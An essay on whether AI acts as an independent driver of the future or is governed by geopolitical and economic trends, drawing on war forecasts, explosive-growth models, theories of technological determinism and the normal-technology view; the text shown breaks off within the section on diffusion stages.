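# Is AI a separate driver of the future, or is it governed by wider geopolitical and economic trends?

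## What it means to call AI a separate driver

Forecasts about the coming decades come from two groups who often work separately. Analysts of war, trade, energy and economic growth extend long-running trends, and many of them mention artificial intelligence (AI) only in passing. AI forecasters estimate how capable AI systems will become and when, but often say little about wars, credit or trade. Whether this division makes sense depends on how AI relates to the other trends. AI might override them, or its course might be determined by money, energy and rivalry between states. It might also be possible to forecast the two separately and combine the results afterwards.

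A forecaster can estimate the chance of a war between great powers before the end of 2040 from history alone, without any assumption about AI. *Great power war*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts about two such wars per century over the past 500 years, or a 2% chance each year. If the years are independent of one another, the chance of at least one war in the fourteen years from 2027 to 2040 is 1 − 0.98<sup>14</sup>, or about 25%. The true rate may have fallen since 1945 because of nuclear weapons, trade and the spread of democracy. Allowing for some fall, the profile's author put the chance of a major great-power war at 45% over 77 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.8% a year, or about 10% by 2040.

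Forecasts of war can also include AI as a cause. According to 80,000 Hours, leaders may decide to strike first if they expect a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI, and with it faster growth or the means to disable a nuclear arsenal. The article's overall estimate of the chance of war, about one in three before 2050, takes AI into account among many other factors but doesn't give a separate figure for it. In *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, a question on the prediction website Metaculus, some 3,300 forecasters put the chance at 22%. The site lists military spending, Taiwan and the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human abilities at any cognitive task, among the factors that raise the risk.

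Other writers barely use AI to explain the risk of war. James Lindsay, drawing on the historian Odd Arne Westad, argued from the resemblance to 1914 that the danger of war is rising in *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2026. He pointed to shifting power, nationalism and leaders who would rather fight now than later, and mentioned AI in one clause near the end. For *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists for the Atlantic Council, a think tank. More than 40% expected a world war within ten years and 58% expected AGI by 2036, and the report presents these as separate findings. Those who expected war mostly named places as the trigger, most often Taiwan and the nearby seas (43%). These answers don't settle whether AI would play a part, since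 a war could start over Taiwan partly because of the chips made there.

### Three claims that writers run together

Someone who doubts that AI is a separate driver may mean any of these:

- **Causes.** AI progress has causes outside AI, such as investment, chips, energy and government policy.
- **Size.** AI's effects are small beside those of other forces.
- **Omission.** A forecaster can leave AI out of a given forecast without much error.

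Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Electricity shows this for the claim about causes. In Victorian England, apprehensive small-town councils stopped electrification for many years. The historian Thomas Hughes described this in *Networks of Power*, and American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* recounts it. The spread of electricity therefore had political causes, but its effects were enormous, and nobody could have forecast twentieth-century industry well while ignoring it.

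Examples for the other two claims have to be imaginary, because real AI plainly has outside causes. Suppose AI advanced at the same pace whatever governments and investors did, and its only important use was to let a drone finish an attack after jamming cut its link to the operator. RAND's *What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) noted that artillery was still far deadlier than small drones in Ukraine, so AI's effect on such a war could be small compared with artillery's. But if the two armies were almost evenly matched, that small advantage might decide who held a city, and a forecaster who ignored AI would get the result wrong. Only the claim about size is true in this example.

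Now suppose that the same unstoppable AI transformed the world economy within ten years. A demographer forecasting how many people over 65 will live in China in 2036 could still leave AI out with little loss of accuracy, even though AI in this scenario has no outside causes and has huge effects. Nearly all of those people are already over 55, and only deaths and migration can change their number.

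Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the next. RAND, an American policy research organisation, described the AI race as "layered atop, rather than distinct from, existing power structures", because AI needs enormous infrastructure, investment and skilled labour. This is evidence about causes, and it also supports RAND's conclusion that smaller countries have little chance of using AI to rise to the top rank as long as those resources stay concentrated. But it is almost no help in forecasting how much AI will change relations between the two countries that have the resources.

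### Drivers, upstream and downstream

A driver is a factor whose change would alter the outcome being forecast. It can have causes of its own. For example, AI could depend on Taiwanese chips at every step and still be a driver of cybercrime.

A trend is *upstream* of AI if changing it would change AI progress, as with the supply of advanced chips. It is *downstream* if changing AI progress would change it, as with losses from online fraud. A trend is *independent* over a stated period if it neither changes AI progress nor changes with it enough to matter for the forecast. For example, the number of older people in China is nearly independent over the next decade.

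*Mutual dependence* means that a trend and AI progress each change the other. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay whose writer disclaims expertise on China, gives an example. China might attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and the loss of Taiwanese chips would then slow AI everywhere. The essay cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker. AI developments could also change whether and when China decides to invade. The essay criticizes AI forecasters for usually assuming that a war over Taiwan would be about AI, and so leaving out a shock that could come before advanced AI.

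A war could also change who has the best AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of more than 350 experts published in July 2026, 53% of respondents said a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate the ability to build leading AI systems in fewer hands.

Mutual dependence changes the arithmetic of a forecast. Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) asks for the chance of reaching that year with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. In 2025 the forecasters' answer was 5%. The chance of that joint outcome is

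P(no AGI) × P(no war, given no AGI).

If war and AGI were independent, a forecaster could estimate the chance of a future with neither by multiplying the chance of no AGI by the chance of no war, and a different specialist could supply each number. But if war is one of the likelier reasons for AGI not to arrive, then war is more common than average in futures without AGI, and this multiplication overestimates the chance of having neither. If the race to AGI is a cause of war, the multiplication underestimates that chance. A forecaster has to know which influence is stronger, which requires separate causal tests.

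A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, is one that people use across most of the economy and that leads to further inventions. If AI is such a technology, it affects many other trends, though some of those effects may take decades to appear.

### The older dispute about technology and history

Historians and sociologists debated this question long before modern AI. *Technological determinism* combines two ideas: that technology develops by its own logic, and that its development determines the shape of society. Scholars often trace it to the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929). Applied to AI, the first idea contradicts the claim about causes and the second contradicts the claim about size, so a critic can reject one idea and keep the other. In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg writes that the theory was attractive because it seemed to explain why developed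 societies come to resemble each other. If science is the same everywhere, the reasoning went, technology should be too. Feenberg says few researchers still believe the theory, but he grants that some of the forces steering technology's development come from technology itself.

The *social shaping of technology* school, which formed in the 1980s, holds that people make choices, often unconsciously, about a technology's design and direction, and that economics, politics and culture influence those choices. Its members accept that technology has effects too. According to The New Atlantis' *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes*, Hughes and the sociologists Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch held that institutions and politics shape invention and that invention shapes them in turn, which amounts to mutual dependence.

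Hughes studied electric power as a system shaped by social pressures as well as by what science and engineering made possible, according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020). His idea of *technological momentum* is that a society can steer a young technology fairly easily, but that the technology becomes much harder to redirect once companies, careers and habits have formed around it. Momentum need not last, and *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's scheme to what happens to large technical systems after they mature. If Hughes is right, the strength of outside influence on AI changes over time, so a study of what governments could do to AI in 2015 may be a poor guide to what they can do in 2035.

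Belief in technological determinism can have effects even if determinism is false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens by citing the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen on this point, and RAND suggests that faith in AI's power may turn out to be AI's greatest impact. 80,000 Hours describes how one government could launch a first strike simply because it fears what another is about to build. Forecasters therefore have to track expectations about AI separately from AI progress, because the two can diverge for years.

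### Why the answer depends on the outcome and the horizon

As of December 2026, AI systems can often complete software tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, so AI progress now helps cause further AI progress. They do not yet match the best people at every kind of work, but RAND's April 2025 remark that human-level AI might be decades away is now out of date. The strongest models come from American companies, with Chinese developers some months behind, and both countries rely on Taiwan for much of their computing power. Governments have begun to intervene directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) records that on 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

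How much this matters depends first on the outcome being forecast. RAND separates AI's *direct* effects on geopolitics, through its use by armies and by political leaders making decisions, from its *indirect* effects, through economic growth, productivity and social stability. A forecast about a drone battle has to account for the direct effects, a forecast about which country will have the larger economy has to account for the indirect ones, and a forecast about a great-power war in 2040 has to account for both. RAND points out that AI could have indirect effects even if it disappoints, because the collapse of an investment bubble could also be destabilising.

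The time horizon matters as well. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts for *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities or amounts that assume some other event does or does not happen. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

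| Outcome | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For cybercrime, the forecast under rapid AI progress is 24% above the forecast under slow progress in 2026 and 52% above it in 2031. An analyst who ignored the pace of AI would therefore make a tolerable forecast for 2026 but a bad one for 2031. For catastrophe, the ratio between the rapid and slow forecasts is largest at the start, but the gap in probability grows from about one percentage point to eight. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest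 economies to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 25% chance of four or more.

Both scenarios in these comparisons include AI, so the gap between them measures the effect of faster AI but cannot show what a world without AI would look like. The panel also disagreed about whether such a world is a useful idea. Its members gave separate probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe and for a catastrophe from any cause, and the institute computed the ratio for each person. For the median expert, AI accounted for about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Forecasters whose answers implied a high share argued that AI now affects every path to catastrophe. Those whose answers implied a low share thought that the other main dangers were substantial and independent of AI.

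The panel took AI progress as given and forecast its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends conditional questions in the opposite direction, about how the expected arrival of AGI changes under different scenarios for investment, strategy and diplomacy. Someone forecasting war in 2040 needs answers to both kinds of question, because a conflict in 2029 could change the AI that exists in 2035, which could in turn change the chance of another conflict.

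## The view that AI will override other trends

A forecast that leaves AI out, or *AI-free baseline*, in effect assumes that AI will not transform the economy or the balance of power in the period it covers. That assumption is nearly harmless in a forecast for next year, but it may well be false by 2060 or 2100, in which case even excellent demographic or energy modelling will not make the forecast reliable. Several writers argue that the assumption has a serious chance of failing this century, and they rely largely on the same piece of growth economics.

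### How growth feeds on itself

Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, and most published projections to 2100 stay close to that rate. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked whether growth might instead become explosive, meaning that world output grows by more than 30% a year.

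The last 150 years look steady, but the last 10,000 do not. On the estimates Davidson used, growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. He explains the pattern as a loop:

1. Output pays for people. When food was scarce, more of it meant a larger population.
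2. More people have more ideas.
3. Ideas raise output, and any number of people can use the same one. A second factory can adopt a solar panel design without taking it from the first. Doubling workers and machines doubles output, so doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it.
4. The extra output pays for still more people, and growth speeds up.
5. From about 1880, families in developed countries had fewer children as they grew richer. Output no longer turned into people, which broke the loop, and growth settled at a steady rate.
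6. If AI can replace researchers and other workers at lower cost, output can pay for AI workers instead. Human population then no longer limits the loop.

The evidence for the early steps is suggestive. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had no contact with one another 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. But five cases are not many, and Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Estimates of ancient output are also too poor to rule out the researcher Ben Garfinkel's proposal that growth was flat for thousands of years before one slow jump between 1500 and 1900. Davidson replies that anyone who prefers this account must still explain why a second jump could not happen.

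### A worked example

Davidson goes through many growth models. One of the simplest is Kremer's, given here with slightly different letters:

Y = A × L<sup>α</sup> × W<sup>1−α</sup>

dA/dt = δ × A<sup>φ</sup> × L<sup>λ</sup>

L = Y / c

- Y is output per year, and A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of workers, including researchers.
- W is a fixed stock of natural resources, such as land.
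- α measures how far extra workers raise output when technology and land stay the same. Doubling L multiplies Y by 2<sup>α</sup>.
- dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves, and δ is a constant that sets its scale.
- φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last.
- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas.
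- c is the output it takes to support one worker. For a medieval farmer that is mostly food, and for an AI worker it is chips and electricity.

The equation L = Y / c completes the feedback loop by making the workforce grow in proportion to output. Together, the three equations imply that the growth rate of output is proportional to Y<sup>k</sup>, where k = λ − (1 − α)(1 − φ). As the economy gets bigger, growth speeds up if k is above zero and slows if k is below zero.

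Davidson cites an estimate of −2.1 for φ from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who used American data and set λ at 1. This estimate is pessimistic, as it means that once technology has doubled, keeping up the same percentage growth takes 8.6 times as much research. If α is 0.9, then k is 1 − 0.1 × 3.1 = 0.69. Suppose output is growing by 3% a year when AI workers become able to do everything that human workers do.

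| Output, compared with the start | Annual growth rate at that point | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 18 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 30 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 37 |
| 16 | 20% | 41 |
| 32 | 33% | 44 |

With a fixed number of workers and the same initial growth of 3%, output would take 81 years to double, and by then growth would have fallen to 0.35%. In the twentieth century, by contrast, research labour grew at a fairly steady rate regardless of output, so growth was steady too. With these values, technology improves by 2% a year only if research labour grows by 6.2% a year. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, so Davidson thinks economic growth will probably slow too without advanced AI.

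The result depends heavily on α. Kremer's high estimate for land's share of output was one-third, which would make α two-thirds and k about −0.03, so growth would no longer speed up. Assuming that AI takes every job on the first day also makes the example too fast, while holding the cost of an AI worker constant makes it too slow.

In his main text, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at over 10%. He got this by multiplying a chance of over 30% that good enough AI arrives in time by a chance of over one in three that explosive growth follows. An appendix gives his figure as about 30%.

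Even the lower number is a problem for ordinary growth projections. Most of those that Davidson examined, including ones that climate researchers use, assume steady technological progress and often borrow the UN's population figures. They describe a century like the last one, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a break from that pattern is. Expert forecasts have a similar limitation. In the most comprehensive survey he found, experts expected output per person to grow by about 2.1% a year to 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But in the survey they saw growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and received no information about advanced AI.

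### Three broader versions of the argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, drew wider conclusions from the same loop in *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021). He argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that the decisive technology would be AI able to automate all the human work that speeds up science and technology. He used this as his standard for *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution, and gave it a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

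Karnofsky also argued that steady growth is a strange assumption. In *This Can't Go On*, he calculated that an economy growing by 2% a year would be 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size in 8,200 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at today's rate must therefore end at some point, in stagnation, explosion or collapse. This is a good reason not to assume that 2% growth will last forever, but a limit 8,200 years away is little guide to what will happen by 2100. For that, Karnofsky's argument depends on his estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. He compared current commentators to passengers on a plane racing down a runway who discuss how to make their seat belts comfortable. He still wanted some people to plan for steady growth, but objected that almost everyone does.

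Karnofsky's dates can be used to roughly weight a baseline forecast that leaves out AI. On his numbers, its assumption has somewhat less than a 90% chance of still holding in 2036, about 50% in 2060 and about one in three in 2100. Such a forecast gradually becomes less useful for later dates, and people with different AI timelines will discount the same population or energy projection by different amounts.

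In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) predicted a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated that the computing hardware available for running AI models was growing 2.5-fold a year and that the models' efficiency was improving tenfold, so the effective number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. Once AI matches the whole human research effort, even much slower growth would take it far beyond that level. They calculated that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end, while their conservative scenario has it rising ten-million-fold. They thought AI would probably match human research effort within two decades and might do so within one.

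One thought experiment illustrates AI-driven acceleration by squeezing the century after 1925 into ten years. People would walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Elections, legal procedures and human deliberation would not speed up to match. A forecast of the timing of elections in 2040 could therefore still be right, but extrapolating the military balance to 2040 might in effect mean looking a hundred years ahead.

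The blogger Scott Alexander applied this view even to population, which changes slowly, in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, an August 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. He began with standard projections, in which China shrinks from 1.4 billion people to 800 million by 2100 and Japan from 125 million to 70 million. He gave ordinary reasons not to panic, such as later retirement, but said his real argument was that "2100 is not a real year". He saw only a 5–10% chance of reaching 2100 without a *technological singularity*, a change so deep that speculating about what follows is pointless. He expected AI, or failing that, genetic engineering for intelligence, to cause it. He had doubts even about forecasts for 2050.

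Alexander also thought it odd to fear both a shortage of workers and mass unemployment caused by machines. "You really have to choose one or the other," he wrote. But a country could run short of nurses while AI replaces its clerks, or have too few workers in 2040 and too many in 2070. He is right, though, that predicting a population's size is separate from predicting its effects. Even if China has 800 million people in 2100, the prediction that it will lack workers could still be wrong.

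| Source | Prediction | When | Consequence for forecasts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | World output grows by more than 30% a year | More than 10%, or about 30%, by 2100 | Growth projections to 2100 depend on a forecast of AI |
| Karnofsky | AI automates research | About 50% by 2060, two-thirds by 2100 | Worth making, but far too dominant |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress in under a decade | Likely once AI matches human research, probably within two decades | Human decisions and institutions fall behind the technology |
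| Astral Codex Ten | A technological singularity | 90–95% by 2100 | Not worth making for 2100, and doubtful for 2050 |

These predictions concern different events, so they disagree less than they seem to. Multiplying Karnofsky's two-thirds chance of the right AI by Davidson's chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows gives at least 22%, close to Davidson's own numbers. Alexander is the outlier. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he also distinguishes AGI from an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. On that view, AGI could arrive some time before other forecasts fail.

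The argument is compatible with outside forces shaping AI. In Davidson's loop, output funds AI workers, so the wider economy affects AI as well as being affected by it, and a deep recession would slow the process. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario likewise depends on developers continuing to scale AI up and nobody agreeing to slow down. These writers claim that AI's effects could be enormous, and that leaving AI out of a long-term forecast is therefore a mistake.

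### What could hold the loop back

The equations above treat all work as one task, but real production involves many, and some may resist automation. In Davidson's example, if machines make bread and cheese a thousand times faster but a person still has to assemble each cheese sandwich, that person's speed limits how many sandwiches get made. Something similar happened in farming. Productivity rose enormously, but once people had enough food, farming shrank to a small part of the economy, so further gains there now barely affect total growth. In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, a single essential task that nobody can automate eventually holds back everything else.

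Davidson accepts that tasks AI can't do or speed up could prevent explosive growth, but he has two main replies. The first is that AI might eventually do every essential task, or firms might reorganise their work to avoid the ones it can't do. The second is that there could be a long period of very fast growth before the slow tasks come to dominate spending. The second reply is enough to matter to a forecaster, because even a boom that ended after five years would make a 2050 forecast that left it out badly wrong. Five years of growth at 30% would multiply world output by 3.7, which would take 44 years at 3%.

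MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how the same objection applies to research. Drug trials take years however clever the researchers are, and laboratories need equipment. They reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could sustain it even if medicine made no progress. They add that AI could design far better experiments, and they allow for a further tenfold increase in research effort to make up for the delays. The point about averages holds only if progress in one field can make up for a lack of it in another. A forecast of life expectancy depends on progress in medicine, and new mathematics can't replace a finished drug trial.

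A different objection is that physical inputs are limited. An essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the world does not have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. In the worked example, output is about 28 times its starting level when growth reaches 30%, so the objection applies at about that point. The essay still expects AI to speed up science and make the future radically different, so its argument does not support relying for long on a forecast that leaves out AI.

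In reply, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human energy production equals only about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that people have used a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper and silicon. The harder question is how quickly the economy could put these resources to use. At 30% annual growth, output doubles every 2.6 years, so mines, power lines and factories would have to expand at roughly that pace unless the economy learned to produce far more value from the same materials. Davidson notes that China's growth averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, though it was catching up with richer countries by adopting their technology. He thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but admitted that he had spent very little time on the question.

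The best documented objection is that ideas get harder to find, and the worked example already includes this. Growth speeds up in that example because the number of AI researchers rises faster than the difficulty of research. The objection becomes much stronger if AI takes over research but people still have to make the goods, a case Aghion and his co-authors also considered. In that case, with φ at −2.1, growth would fall by more than three-quarters each time technology doubled. Davidson replies that AI researchers would also turn to automating production, which is plausible but adds another step to the argument.

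He also notes that the rate at which ideas become harder to find varies by field. Estimates of φ are about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, far above the −2.1 for the economy as a whole. If that continues, AI workers could quickly become cheaper and more numerous even while progress elsewhere is slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that AI doing AI research would accelerate software progress without any extra hardware. For that acceleration to last, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance.

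Events since then support one step of the argument, the substitution of AI for human researchers, but only in software research. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that AI matched experts on self-contained machine-learning problems with time limits of up to about four hours. By December 2026, AI could often complete day-long software tasks and was doing a growing share of AI research. The loop should start in this field, since software experiments run on computers and need no drug trials or mines. However, research may not be speeding up as much as AI's share of the work is growing, because the tasks left to people, or a shortage of computing power, could limit the pace, as in the sandwich example. AI's growing role in research also doesn't show that it can run factories, or that the economy will grow fast enough to pay for ever more AI workers. Those later steps depend on how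 quickly firms adopt AI and on its effect on growth, which the economist Daron Acemoglu expects to be modest over the coming decade.

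## The view that wider trends will govern AI

People who expect forces outside AI to determine its course tend to hold one of two views. The *selection view* holds that competition for profit and military power determines which technologies people build, so one group or another would have developed AI. On this view, AI's effects could be enormous. The *slow-diffusion view* holds that companies, laws and habits limit how fast a new technology changes anything, so AI's effects will take decades even if the systems improve quickly. Its best-known supporters reject the idea that technology follows a fixed course.

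### Why inventions might come in a fixed order

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) asked how true this is. He split the question into whether technology develops in a fixed order and whether a given technology forces a society to take a given shape.

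He thought Marx was broadly right about the order of inventions. A society can't reach the age of steam without passing through the age of the hand-mill, or nuclear power without electricity. He pointed out that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that technology rarely leaps ahead. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. He also thought that many scientists could predict in general terms what would be possible 25 or even 50 years later.

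Heilbroner gave two reasons for such an order. Inventors can't get far ahead of what people already know, and a new machine depends on what other industries can make. James Watt's steam engine needed large iron cylinders cast accurately enough to fit a piston, so the steam age could not begin until metalworking reached that standard. Heilbroner considered this grounds for further research, but well short of proof.

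Heilbroner was more cautious about how far technology shapes society. Technology largely determines what kinds of workers and managers production needs, but the Soviet Union and the United States ran similar factories under opposite political systems. He expected the computer to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but wouldn't guess whether they would work for capitalists or commissars. Most questions that analysts of war and world order ask are of this political kind, which he thought technology leaves open.

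Heilbroner also explained why technology seems to move by itself. In a market economy, thousands of firms respond to prices and profits, and nobody decides the overall result, so people experience new machines as an outside force. He therefore tied determinism to a particular period of history, in which markets and science push technology forward and governments have little control over it. He thought the problem would fade if governments gained far more control.

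### Selection by competition

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could produce such an order, which he called *military–economic adaptationism*. It works roughly as follows:

1. States and firms try out different technologies and ways of organising themselves.
2. Some of these make their users richer or stronger.
3. Rivals have to copy them or risk losing markets, territory or independence.
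4. Over time the effective technologies spread, whether or not people like what comes with them.

After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, for example, it built railways, telegraph lines and a modern army within about two generations, partly to avoid becoming a colony.

Dafoe argued that determinists and their critics can both be right because they look at different scales. Historians who study one laboratory see people arguing and making choices, but those who study several centuries and continents see competition eliminate many of those choices. Forecasts to 2040 fall between these scales, since fifteen years may be too short for competition to have this effect.

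The mechanism also weakens when competition between states weakens. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that governments speed up the adoption of technology when they fear attack or coercion by other states, and that this fear depends on how power is distributed among them. PoliSciData's summary of research on the question reports that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated, and that changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. This order is consistent with competition being the cause, although a third factor could have caused both. Most countries got the technology in question from abroad, so the evidence is a better guide to how AI spreads than to how it is invented.

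The selection view implies that geopolitics drives AI progress. Rivalry between states could also cause both faster AI progress and war. A forecaster who saw the two rise together might wrongly conclude that AI was causing the wars.

### AI as the inevitable result

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, takes the selection view to its extreme. It holds that the tree of possible technologies is "discovered, not forged", and supports this with cases of different people and societies developing similar things. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Hernán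 Cortés reached the Aztecs, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, although the peoples of Europe and the Americas had been separated for more than 10,000 years.

For AI, they also argue that automating whole jobs is more profitable than building tools to help human workers. In their example, a cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without a cleaner. Firms and countries that automate whole jobs will therefore outcompete those that don't, and the rest will have to follow. For this reason they reject the hope that companies will build only tools that help workers, and they think governments can delay full automation but can't prevent it.

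Barnett and colleagues expect machines to take over virtually all jobs and growth to accelerate, so they could accept most of what Davidson and Karnofsky predict. But they don't consider AI a separate cause, because they think physical limits and economic incentives make it inevitable. If OpenAI had never existed, they would expect another company to have built much the same systems, though a world without competition might have built something else. Their view supports the claim that AI has outside causes, but it contradicts the claims that AI's effects are small or that forecasters can ignore it.

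Governments held back nuclear power and human cloning, which look like counterexamples to this view. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and dams do the same job, and that cloning would bring no competitive advantage for decades. They think AI is better compared with technologies that have no good substitute. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years.

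The point about substitutes is a good one, but the reply on cloning makes the theory hard to test. Barnett and colleagues add that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, and by that reasoning any successful restraint could be a delay that hasn't ended yet. Nuclear weapons, which they offer as a technology that nobody could resist, are also a mixed case, because only nine countries have them and many others could have built them.

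Two opponents of determinism, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, agree with Barnett and colleagues that AI is no easier to contain than nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that limiting nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes force, and worked at all only because enriched uranium is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and think rival states can match the leading systems within months.

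Other critics accept that competition matters but deny that it determines the outcome. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that humanity may become better at acting together, and that a well-coordinated civilisation could choose its path. He calls this a major hole in the argument. The essay *No True Scotland* collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, which suggests that more paths were open than the ones people took.

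A forecaster may not need to settle this dispute, because Barnett and colleagues concede that governments can cause delays. If full automation is certain to come eventually, but political choices decide whether it comes in 2035 or 2060, a forecast of the world economy in 2045 depends almost entirely on those choices.

### Whether competition explains when and where AI arrived

Barnett and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4 to test how soon an invention arrives once it is possible. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so on their account the invention came almost as soon as it could have.

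This is fair evidence that nobody could have built GPT-4 much earlier, but weaker evidence that someone was bound to build it so soon. The computing power a model needs depends on the training methods available, so the 2020 date depends on methods that researchers had to invent. GPT-4 is also a single case, chosen after the fact. Hero of Alexandria made a steam-driven device in antiquity, long before anyone used steam to run a mill, and nobody can count the inventions that were possible for centuries but never appeared.

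The theory also doesn't explain why enough computing power existed around 2020. That computing power depended on decades of spending by chipmakers and their customers, much of it for purposes other than AI. A poorer or less connected world might have developed the same technologies in the same order, but decades later. The Aztec example fits this reading. The Spanish and the Aztecs had much in common, but the Spanish had steel and guns. Even if both societies were on the same path, the Spanish were far ahead.

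Selection through competition explains even less well where a technology takes hold. Heilbroner writes that interchangeable parts were first developed in France, then independently in England, but failed in both countries for lack of government interest or demand. They took hold in the United States, where the government supported them, wages were high and there was no guild tradition. Whether the idea became an industry depended on these local conditions. Similarly, competition can explain why American and Chinese companies both pursue advanced AI, but a historian would have to look at investors, laws, universities and access to chips to explain why the Americans led.

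The selection view therefore gives good reasons to expect a competitive industrial world to produce something like AI, but it is a poor guide to the decade or country in which this would happen.

### Four stages between an invention and its effects

The slow-diffusion view covers what happens after a technology has been invented, which is where the selection view stops. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They call it "normal" because they expect it to change the world as earlier powerful technologies did, over decades and through choices that people and institutions make.

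They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides on the same argument.

| Stage | Example | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Research, computing power, and learning from use in the real world |
| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Turning a capable but unreliable model into something people can depend on |
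| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people take to learn a tool and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and professional rules |

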